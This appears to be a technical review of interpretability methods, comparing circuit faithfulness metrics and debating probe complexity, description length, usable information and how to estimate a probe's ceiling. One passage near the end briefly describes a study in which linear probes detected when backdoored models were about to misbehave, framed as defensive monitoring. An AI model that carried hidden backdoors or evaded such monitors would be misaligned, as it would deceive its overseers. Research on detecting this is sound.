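### Four ways to compare a circuit with a model

The table compares four measures on invented prompts with two possible answers. In every row, the circuit's logit difference is 1 away from the model's, and the empty circuit's is 0. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's, and is 0 when they are identical.

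| Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Signed ratio | Distance from 1 | KL divergence | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 10 | 0.12 | Yes |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | −4 | 5 | 0.12 | No |

The signed ratio is the only one that shows whether the circuit overshoots or undershoots, but it becomes huge when the model is nearly undecided. The distance from 1 has the same weakness. KL divergence avoids the division and covers every possible output, but it has no fixed value that means "explains nothing". It can also fail numerically, as when Wu and colleagues got infinite values on Pythia-160M because the computer had rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. Agreement on the answer is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

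*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) proposes a bounded version of the distance for circuits that explain a single prompt. The score is 1 minus the distance, with a minimum of 0. Wu and Barez tested it on multiple-choice questions about marketing, measuring how much more probability Llama-3.2-1B gave the right option than the average wrong one. The floor for this difference was the model's result on a corrupted version of the question.

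On one question, the full model scored 0.17, the circuit 0.09 and the floor 0.39. The signed ratio was 1.32, even though the circuit did worse than the model, because the corruption had raised the score and made both the numerator and the denominator negative. The bounded score was 0.68, which is more sensible.

The bounded score still depends on the denominator. On a second question, the circuit missed the model's result by 0.14, and on a third by 1.09. The circuit scored 0 on both because each miss was larger than the gap between the model and its floor. Reporting the raw difference as well would distinguish these cases.

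### Circuits that repeat successes but not errors

Average scores also barely reflect a model's mistakes when mistakes are rare. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits make the same choices as the model, separating prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. On the name-completion task, they tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections that have little effect, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

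| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right (%) | Agreement when the model is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| ACDC | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3 | 11.8 |
| EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1 | 41.7 |
| Edge Pruning | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3 | 11.4 |
| Edge Pruning | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

There were only two possible names, so a circuit that always gave the right one would score 100 per cent in the first agreement column and 0 in the second. Under mean ablation, three of the four circuits came close to those scores. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced more of the model's errors but still fewer than half, even though all three automated methods were meant to match the model's full output. The circuit with the highest faithfulness reproduced the fewest errors. But a circuit with a faithfulness near 1 could also miss most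 of them. Under resampling, the Edge Pruning circuit scored 1.002 and reproduced less than a fifth of the errors.

The circuit failed to reproduce some of the model's errors because Wang and colleagues had left out parts of the model that contributed to them. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to restore at particular token positions and added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by 0.41 points. In one case they traced, a restored computation weakened a head that copied the right name and strengthened another that suppressed that name, so the circuit gave the same wrong answer as the model.

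Circuits agree less with a model's errors than with its correct answers partly because models often make mistakes on close calls, where even a small mismatch between circuit and model can flip the answer. On one set of science questions, a circuit for Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 80.0 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at correct answers that were as close as the errors, agreement fell to 46.7 per cent. On name completion, however, a gap remained after this adjustment.

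Error agreement can also improve for the wrong reason. In a follow-up test on name completion, simply shifting a circuit's output towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many errors as using replacement activations from prompts the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat error agreement as a necessary but insufficient test.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so its rankings matter as well as its values. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often each circuit gave the model's answer on 100 others. For one task, comparing years, they counted correct answers instead. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness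 score did worse on the second test.

They ran four automated methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks. With resample ablation in both tests, KL divergence misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Scores based on logit or probability differences did about as badly overall.

Most of these mistakes were small. The preferred circuit did worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method, and with 100 test prompts, one point equals one prompt. Some rankings would probably change with a new test set. But there were also larger mistakes in a separate experiment, where Geng and colleagues made the circuits by editing known ones. Of the 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling, 333 involved a loss of at least five points.

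Zero ablation looked much worse, misranking 53.4 per cent of the edited pairs on the year-comparison task, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Some of that disagreement is expected because the second test still used resampling, which put the circuits in different conditions.

Geng and colleagues blame the conditions that ablation creates. The components in a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and when those inputs are artificial, a circuit may score well because it handles them better. To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals, leaving the circuits unchanged. They reversed the ranking in 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, which gave them many chances to succeed, but counted a reversal only if it also held on new prompts.

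### Where sample size matters

With enough training examples, a full probe does at least as well as a small one, so the ratio of their scores falls to 1 or below. A circuit's ratio depends on the model and the ablation, and it can stay at 1.5 however many prompts are used, because more prompts only make the estimate more precise.

Sample size does matter when researchers choose the circuit, because they rank components by average effects over a limited set of prompts. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured how many edges the resulting circuits shared. Circuits from their new scoring method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and usually more, with similar faithfulness. But more prompts of the same kind can't remove all the variation between circuits. When Wu and colleagues reworded the verb-agreement sentences, GPT-2 small's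 circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges.

The score also depends on the test data. Hanna and Mueller scored their garden-path circuits on the same few sentences they had used to find them, so the scores might not hold for new sentences. Measuring rare events requires especially large test sets. Zhang and colleagues' 26,000 prompts included only 225 errors, so the 75.1 per cent they report has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

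## Should a probe be as simple or as powerful as possible?

The answer depends on what researchers want the full probe's score to estimate. Some want to know what a network has already computed about a property, so they keep the probe too simple to compute the property itself. Others want to know how much information about the property the representation contains in any form, so they train the strongest probe they can. These aims imply different ceilings and lead to different conclusions about a small probe that beats a full one.

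### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the best-known case for simple probes. If a representation preserves its input, a flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from it. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned more than what the network learned.

To measure the probe's share, they invented the random-tag control task and the selectivity score that Durrani and colleagues later used on BERT.

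The probes predicted 45 part-of-speech tags from the first layer of ELMo and were trained on about 40,000 sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

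A hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random tags, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, the usual remedy, randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe was using word identity to guess the tag.

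But a selective probe can miss information. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0 per cent accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent with a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the second probe, because a simpler one may miss some of what ELMo represents about syntax.

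A more basic objection is that accuracy on random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. Other tests suggested that this method learned very little by itself, yet it got 74.48 per cent of random tags right. Each random tag is assigned to a particular word, so a representation that identifies the word makes its tag easier to memorise.

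Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to address a specific concern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. However, each control probe used the penalty chosen for the real one, which may have hurt its performance.

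### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite approach. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected log loss (the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives the right label) is an upper bound on it. The loss equals H(T | R) plus a nonnegative penalty for imperfect predictions, so a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should choose the probe that predicts best, however complex it is, and has no reason to distinguish between a probe that finds structure and one that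 learns the task.

They also objected to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Maximising selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Awkwardly, their definition sets the same ceiling for every layer that preserves the input, including layers with random weights. A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. If every sentence also produces different activations, the activations identify the sentence and lose none of that information. BERT's representation of a sentence then contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

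The ceiling is therefore almost trivial, because it measures how predictable the label is from the text, not what the network has done. The argument extends even to small subsets of coordinates. If a single coordinate takes a different value for every word in every sentence, it also identifies the sentence, so its population faithfulness is 1. This is an idealisation, since real activations have limited precision, but it shows how little an unrestricted ceiling can distinguish.

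Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They conclude that perfect probes would teach us about language rather than representations, and recommend that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information. Sion takes a similar view of his own experiments, which aim to find out how a model organises and uses information already in its input.

Their experiments also showed a version of the small-probe reversal. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's representation contains at least as much information, because it identifies the word and the word determines the fastText vector. Yet for parts of speech, the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, even though they trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and kept the best.

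In Turkish, the tags had an entropy of 3.03 bits. The BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.23, so their estimated information was 2.67 and 2.80 bits. The fastText estimate was thus 105 per cent of the BERT estimate. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training set of about 38,000 words, from which the BERT probe had to learn what fastText already provided. More powerful probes therefore don't guarantee a valid ceiling in practice.

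Powerful probes can also measure something other than what the researcher intended. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) used linear regression to remove information about chemical composition from a model's activations, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression had an R-squared of about −0.003, but boosted decision trees reached 0.68 to 0.95 by using nonlinear traces that the removal had missed. The researchers treat the trees' score as inflated because they wanted to measure what remained linearly accessible, but it is a more accurate estimate of mutual information than the ridge score.

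### Charging a probe for the data it needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The clearer the relationship between representations and labels, the shorter her message can be.

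Their online code works like this:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe design, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without using a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.
3. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label costs −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the probe gave it. That comes to 1 bit for a probability of a half and 4 bits for a probability of a sixteenth.
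5. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process with blocks of roughly doubling size.

Alice never sends the probe's weights, because Bob can train an identical probe himself. But a probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, so Alice has to send extra bits to correct it. The total number of bits therefore depends on the whole learning curve, not just the final score.

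Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task with a probe that had two hidden layers. Message lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags had a longer description length, meaning they took more bits to send (about 75 per cent more). Description length was also more stable across probe designs. Of the ten designs tested, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

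A second method gave similar results. In this one, Alice does send the weights, and training removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save in sending the tags. For real tags, 33 to 75 of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer survived, compared with 137 to 481 for random tags. Training also removed inputs, keeping 406 to 750 of ELMo's 1,024 coordinates for real tags, depending on the layer.

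The main objection is that description length depends on choices about the probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out that sending weights requires a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely, and that a researcher can pick one that favours a preferred probe. The online code needs no explicit prior, but changing the probe's design or penalty still changes how quickly it learns. The amount of data matters too, because the extra bits needed at the start are a smaller share of the total when there are many more labels to send.

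### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures only the information that a chosen family of predictors V, such as all linear probes, can use. This usable information is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach without the representation, minus the lowest any member can reach with it.

If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it equals the population R-squared times the target's variance, up to a constant that depends on the units.

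Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. An encrypted message contains the same information as its plain text for someone with unlimited computing power. A reader who can't break the code can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information for that reader. Similarly, a network can turn a property into a form that a linear probe can read, so usable information can differ between layers.

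Adding features cannot lower usable information as long as the family allows a predictor to ignore them. Xu and colleagues built this condition into their definition for one input, and *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended it to several inputs. The proof follows the earlier argument for an upper bound.

This guarantee doesn't hold, even with unlimited data, if the probe family can't ignore inputs. Suppose a probe must give all its features equal weight, and the target equals the first feature. Adding an independent noise feature with the same variance lowers the probe's R-squared from 1 to 0.5. The guarantee also doesn't hold when comparing probes from different families, such as a neural network on 20 features and a linear probe on 768.

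The third problem arises when researchers train a probe on one measure and report another. Suppose a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in 30, 40 and 30 per cent of examples, and the share of positive labels is 40 per cent at −1, 60 per cent at 0 and zero at 1. Without the feature, a probe that always predicts "negative" is right 64 per cent of the time. Logistic regression with unlimited data lowers its log loss by using the feature, but it predicts "positive" only at −1, and its accuracy falls to 58 per cent. The feature adds usable information in Xu and colleagues' sense but makes the fitted probe less accurate. When a small probe leads for this reason, more training data would not remove its lead.

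Limited data can also make the estimate inaccurate. Xu and colleagues bound the error by a term for how well the family can fit random noise, plus a term that depends only on the number of examples and the range of the loss. Both usually shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, but the first is larger for more flexible families. Their estimate also uses the same examples to fit and score the predictor, so it can't be negative but can be much too high. Scoring probes on held-out data avoids this upward bias, but can make extra features appear to remove information.

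Hewitt and colleagues say that usable information doesn't measure how efficiently a probe learns. Under this measure, training is an attempt to find the best probe in a given family. The researcher chooses the family, and Hewitt and colleagues regard that choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

They introduced conditional probing, which measures what a representation adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline and the representation together, train another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation, and subtract the second score from the first. In ELMo, the first contextual layer beat the second by 0.04 bits on coarse part-of-speech tags when they subtracted the word embeddings' score from each layer's score, and by 0.02 bits when they conditioned on the embeddings. The second layer had lost some information that was already in the embeddings,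 but less of the information that context adds.

This also clarifies completeness. In the earlier example with redundant copies, the 748 remaining features could explain 0.3 of the variance by themselves but added only 0.1 to what the chosen 20 explained. Removing the 20 and probing the rest estimates the 0.3, while conditional probing estimates the 0.1.

*Pareto Probing* plots accuracy against complexity for many probes, rather than choosing one level of complexity, and keeps each probe that no other beats on both measures. Pimentel and colleagues argue that seeking only simplicity or only accuracy gives silly results. A representation that only identifies the word looks best for tagging if researchers want only simple probes, and if they want only accuracy, they are just building the best tagger. On a harder task, reconstructing the grammatical structure of whole English sentences, BERT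 scored 0.57 on their summary of the whole curve and fastText scored 0.40.

### Three things that "complexity" can mean

These debates often use "complexity" for three quantities that can vary separately.

A probe's function class is the set of relationships it can represent. Hewitt and Liang changed this class by adding a hidden layer while keeping the same inputs. The choice of class matters when a property has no linear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites nonlinear probes that recovered syntax more accurately than linear ones in several languages. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that probes with products of activations beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUC on an agreement task that involved comparing tokens. But a larger class doesn't always help. In one test from *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe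 scored 0.560 and 0.572 on two layers of a small transformer, while a network with one hidden layer scored 0.525 and 0.517.

A probe's number of inputs can change while its function class stays linear, as in the small-probe effect. Researchers who study this effect directly call their work intrinsic probing. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) aims to find the k neurons that carry the most information about a property. Choosing about 50 of 768 neurons by adding one at a time and retraining for each candidate would take more than 37,000 probes, so the paper trains one probe that works with any subset.

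Researchers can vary the amount of training data while keeping the probe class and inputs the same. When Hewitt and Liang trained on 10 per cent and 1 per cent of their sentences, selectivity for parts of speech improved. Voita and Titov's online code measures dependence on the amount of data more systematically.

Lee and Kondor's theory gives a reason to treat the number of inputs differently from the function class. If two models have the same kind of linear output layer and always give identical outputs, under mild conditions their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates, possibly with a shift. A linear probe on one model therefore has an exact equivalent on the other, but a probe that needs 20 coordinates in one may need all 768 in the other. A small k therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as the representation. This objection is weaker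 for neurons inside an MLP layer, where the axes are not arbitrary because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

### How each approach judges a 20-feature probe

In the worked example with 1,000 training examples, the 20-feature probe had an R-squared of 0.49, compared with 0.32 for the full probe with the best ridge penalty. The approaches imply different interpretations of this lead.

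Selectivity would favour the small probe almost regardless of its accuracy, because 20 weights can't memorise many random labels. This makes it a dangerous score to use in a faithfulness ratio. In Durrani and colleagues' results on BERT, the ratio for parts of speech would be 219 per cent, although the small probe was slightly less accurate.

When estimating mutual information, the reversal means only that the full probe is a poor estimator. All 768 features contain at least as much information as 20 of them, so the small probe's result is also a lower bound for the full set, and a tighter one than the full probe's. The same is true when estimating the information usable by linear probes. The other 748 features add 0.1 to the population R-squared, so the measured drop of 0.17 comes from poor estimation.

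Description length partly measures how much data a probe needs, so the small probe's lead counts as real. To see how long the lead lasts, suppose Alice sends the target values in blocks that double in size, starting with 250, and each probe predicts a normal distribution with the correct variance. The table shows how many fewer bits she sends on average with the small probe than with the tuned full one.

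| Examples to send | Bits saved by the small probe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 450 |
| 4,000 | 600 |
| 8,000 | 460 |
| 16,000 | −300 |

The full probe has the better test score from about 3,100 examples, but its total message is still longer at 8,000 examples because it uses so many bits on the early ones. These figures assume that Bob already knows which 20 features to use. Telling him would take about 130 bits, since there are roughly 2¹³⁰ ways to choose 20 features from 768. Even with those bits included, the small probe's message would be about 120 bits shorter at 1,000 examples. Including them is a fair way to account for selection, because Alice can look at all the labels before choosing the features.

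Under the approach in *Pareto Probing*, which probe is better depends on how complexity is measured. By number of inputs, the small probe is both simpler and more accurate, so the full probe is ruled out. By the rank of the weight matrix, they are equally complex, because each has a single output. By the overall size of the weights, the full probe is simpler, because ridge shrinks its weight vector to a length of about 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the small probe. On that measure, neither probe is both simpler and more accurate than the other.

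### Information the network doesn't use

All these scores depend only on activations and labels, so they can't establish whether a network uses the property, however simple or powerful the probe is. If two networks had identical activations at one layer but different layers after it, every score would be the same for both, even if only one of them used the property.

Several recent experiments show how much the features a probe detects can differ from those that affect the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It ranked SAE latents by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 per cent. Removing the latents that ranked highly on both changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared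 with 6 per cent for equally large sets that ranked highly only for alignment and 1 per cent for random ones.

A component can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but changing those tokens didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the object tokens did affect the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

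Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes with control tasks, followed by an intervention. In amnesic probing, a researcher removes a probe's direction w from the activations h,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the removed direction probably mattered, although the removal may also have damaged other information. If it doesn't, the model may still use the property, because redundant features can carry it along other directions. *Refit the Probe* makes a related objection, that ablating a single direction does not test whether a property is necessary.

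Decodability is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a study of models with hidden backdoors, in which a simple linear probe detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a model was about to misbehave. A monitor like this only needs to detect the behaviour reliably, whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

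## How should the ceiling be defined?

A full probe's test score depends on what the representation contains and on how well training extracted it. To measure what share of the contents a subset holds, a researcher needs a denominator that depends only on the contents. The table lists seven possible ceilings.

| Ceiling | What it is meant to estimate | What it needs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
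| Full probe as fitted | Best linear score with unlimited data | Training and test labels | Too low, sometimes by a huge margin |
| Tuned full probe | Best linear score with unlimited data | Validation data as well | Too low |
| Best validated probe over nested subsets | Best score within reach of the present data | A feature ranking and validation data | Slightly too low |
| Extrapolated learning curve | Best score with unlimited data | Scores at several training sizes | Either way, depending on the curve |
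| Direct estimate of explained variance | Best linear R-squared with unlimited data | Assumptions about the features and noise | Right on average if the assumptions hold |
| Supervised skyline | What features built from known concepts can do | Labels for every relevant concept | Too low if concepts are missing |
| Best prediction from the input | The most that any layer could contain | A known data-generating process or a very strong predictor | Too low if fitted, too high if simply set to 1 |

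### Ceilings taken from trained probes

The first three candidates are the scores of trained probes, which on average fall below the population score. In the worked example, the population R-squared is 0.60, but the full probe trained on 1,000 examples scores −0.73 without a penalty and 0.32 with the best ridge penalty.

For the third candidate, a researcher ranks the features, trains probes on the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all p, and uses the probe with the best validation score as the ceiling. The small probe is one of these probes, so it can't beat the ceiling on the validation data, and it can do so on fresh test data only by luck. This removes the reversal, but it makes faithfulness depend on the number of labeled examples. With 1,000 examples, the 20-feature probe is the best at 0.49, so its faithfulness is 1, although it holds only 0.83 of the signal. With 5,000 examples, the tuned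 full probe is the best at 0.54, and the faithfulness of the same 20 features is 0.93. This ceiling describes what is achievable with the available labels, which is sometimes what a researcher wants to know.

More careful tuning would help a little. If the full probe had no penalty on the 20 strong features and a heavy one on the other 748, it would reach about 0.51 with 1,000 examples by the ridge formulas, slightly better than the small probe. It would still be 0.09 short of the population score, because 1,000 examples contain too little information about the 748 weak weights for any penalty to recover them.

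### Extrapolating the learning curve

A researcher can also train the full probe on several sample sizes, fit a curve to the scores and use the level where it flattens as the ceiling. The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the shape chosen for the curve. In the worked example, tuned ridge scores 0.321 with 1,000 examples and 0.493 with 3,000. If the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, these two scores imply a limit of 0.58. If the score approaches its limit exponentially, they imply 0.52.

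The unpenalised probe gives a worse answer. Extrapolating its scores of −0.73 and 0.46 at the same sizes with the 1/n curve gives an R-squared of 1.06, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. The shortfall for that probe is actually proportional to 1/(n − p − 1), and extrapolating with that curve gives 0.60, but we know the correct curve only because the example has independent, normally distributed features.

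There is no such formula for real probes. Sion's control probe, described earlier, scored 0.621 with about 421 training worlds and 0.752 with about 852. A 1/n curve through those points predicts a limit of 0.88 with unlimited data, but the probe scored 0.886 after he added more worlds. A sensible check is to leave out the largest training size, extrapolate to it from the smaller ones and see how far off the prediction is.

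### Estimating the ceiling without a good probe

For R-squared, it is sometimes possible to estimate how well the best linear predictor would do without having a probe that comes anywhere near it. When examples outnumber features, the tool is adjusted R-squared, which most statistics software prints by default:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − training R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Least squares with p weights and an offset can cancel p + 1 of the n independent pieces of noise in the training targets. On average, the squared training errors therefore add up to the noise variance times n − p − 1, instead of n. Dividing their sum by n − p − 1 corrects exactly for the overfitting.

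In the worked example with 1,000 examples, the training R-squared averages about 0.9075, and

1 − 0.0925 × 999/231 = 0.60

which is the population score. The standard error is about 0.04. Even with 800 examples, where the same probe has a test R-squared of −9.3, adjusted R-squared still averages 0.60, though its standard error grows to about 0.10. Applied to the 20 chosen features, the formula gives 0.50. The ratio of the two is 0.83, with a standard error of roughly 0.05 at 1,000 examples. The test scores of the tuned ridge probes gave 1.53.

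The researcher must choose the 20 features on other data, because the formula doesn't correct for selection. It also assumes that noise is independent across examples. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, found that this assumption can fail with real text. They predicted wine scores from tasting notes, and an estimator with the same correction was badly biased when the number of examples was close to the number of features. They suspect that groups of near-identical notes with similar scores caused the bias. Probing datasets that fill a few templates with different words could cause the same problem.

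### When features outnumber examples

With fewer examples than features, least squares fits the training data perfectly and adjusted R-squared has no meaning. Kong and Valiant use a different method that never estimates the weights. Scale the features to have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, and centre the target y. For two examples i and j, multiply

yᵢ × yⱼ × (xᵢ · xⱼ)

where xᵢ · xⱼ is the sum of the products of their feature values. If the target depends on the features, examples with similar targets tend to have similar features, and the product is positive on average. Its expected value is the sum of the squared weights of the best linear predictor, which for such features equals the variance that the predictor explains. Averaging over all pairs gives the estimate, and dividing by the variance of y turns it into an R-squared.

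This works with little data because it estimates a single number. A few hundred examples give very poor estimates of the 768 individual weights, but the errors largely cancel in the sum. With p weights and n examples, the error is of order √(p + n)/n, so the estimate becomes informative once n is some multiple of √p, whereas learning the weights requires n proportional to p. In the worked example with 500 training examples, the estimate would centre on 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.1, while tuned ridge would have a test R-squared of only 0.20. With 200 examples, the standard error would be about 0.2, too large for a useful ratio.

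*Residual variance and the signal-to-noise ratio in high-dimensional linear models* (Dicker, 2012) had already shown that, for normally distributed features, the noise variance can be estimated even when the weights cannot, without assuming that only a few weights matter. Kong and Valiant dropped the normality requirement and assumed only that extreme values are not too common. The target also does not have to be a linear function plus independent noise. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference for Multivariate High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2025) extends this work to several targets at once, estimating the share of their total variance that the features explain.

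The hard part is knowing how the features correlate. Verzelen and Gassiat (2016), in *Adaptive estimation of High-Dimensional Signal-to-Noise Ratios*, showed that reliable estimates are possible in far fewer situations if the distribution of the features is unknown. The pair average weights each direction's contribution by its variance, so if the features are left unscaled, a signal in a direction with a variance of 0.01 counts for a hundredth of what it should. Kong and Valiant correct for this by combining the pair average with similar averages over longer chains of examples. For high accuracy, the correction needs almost as many labelled examples as features, and they prove that no method can do much better. Without a limit on how small the variances or how large the weights can be, no method can even tell pure signal from pure noise with far fewer examples than features.

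This matters for activations, whose variance is often concentrated in a few directions. But a researcher can learn the correlations from unlabelled text, which is easy to get, and rescale the activations before using any labels. Kong and Valiant did this for the wine reviews and got promising estimates with up to 9,000 features. The unlabelled text has to resemble the labelled examples, or the rescaling will be wrong.

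For yes-or-no labels, their guarantee requires normally distributed features, labels that follow the logistic model, and equally common classes. They also tested the method on separating images of handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 using 784 pixels, where those conditions clearly fail. Unpenalised logistic regression still fitted 1,500 training images perfectly and generalised poorly, while the new method gave a reasonable estimate of the best linear classifier's error from fewer than 400 images. This is encouraging, but one image dataset is weak evidence that the method would work on language models.

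### A skyline built from known concepts

If a few SAE latents do badly, the reason could be that the SAE is poor or that no short list of features would do well. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) distinguish these cases by using labels to build a reference set of features, which they call a skyline.

They had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store...". Each sentence has three relevant attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of them appears first. To get the feature for each value of an attribute, such as "the next name is Mary", they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. Adding a sentence's three features to the overall average approximates its activation.

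Makelov and colleagues then replaced the activations of groups of attention heads with these approximations and divided the resulting average logit difference by the unmodified model's, which was about 3.3. In a second test, they removed the approximation and left only what it had missed. They ran the same tests on SAEs, which allowed a comparison between dictionaries of the same kind. Some SAEs trained on sentences from this task came close to the skyline, including in how well researchers could use them to change one attribute without changing the others.

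A skyline is a demanding standard but not a strict limit, since somebody might find better features. It also depends on choosing the right attributes, which Makelov and colleagues call crucial. They could take theirs from the earlier circuit analysis, but most tasks have no such analysis. For a probe on a single property, the skyline adds little, because the natural supervised feature is one direction learned from the labels. A full linear probe is already that direction, so the skyline would share its estimation error.

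### Floors, ceilings and headroom

The last candidate looks past the representation to the text or data that went into the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, pairs it with a stricter floor than guessing. The researcher names a target T, the full input I, and some simple part or summary of the input, O. The floor is the best R-squared that anyone could reach from O, the ceiling is the best from I, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe's normalised score is

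U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

As with mutual information, no probe of any form on the network's activations can beat this ceiling in the population. A small probe and a full probe on the same layer have the same ceiling, so if the small probe does better, it has the higher U. But U doesn't measure the share of the layer's information that the small probe's features hold, because the input may support predictions that the layer no longer supports.

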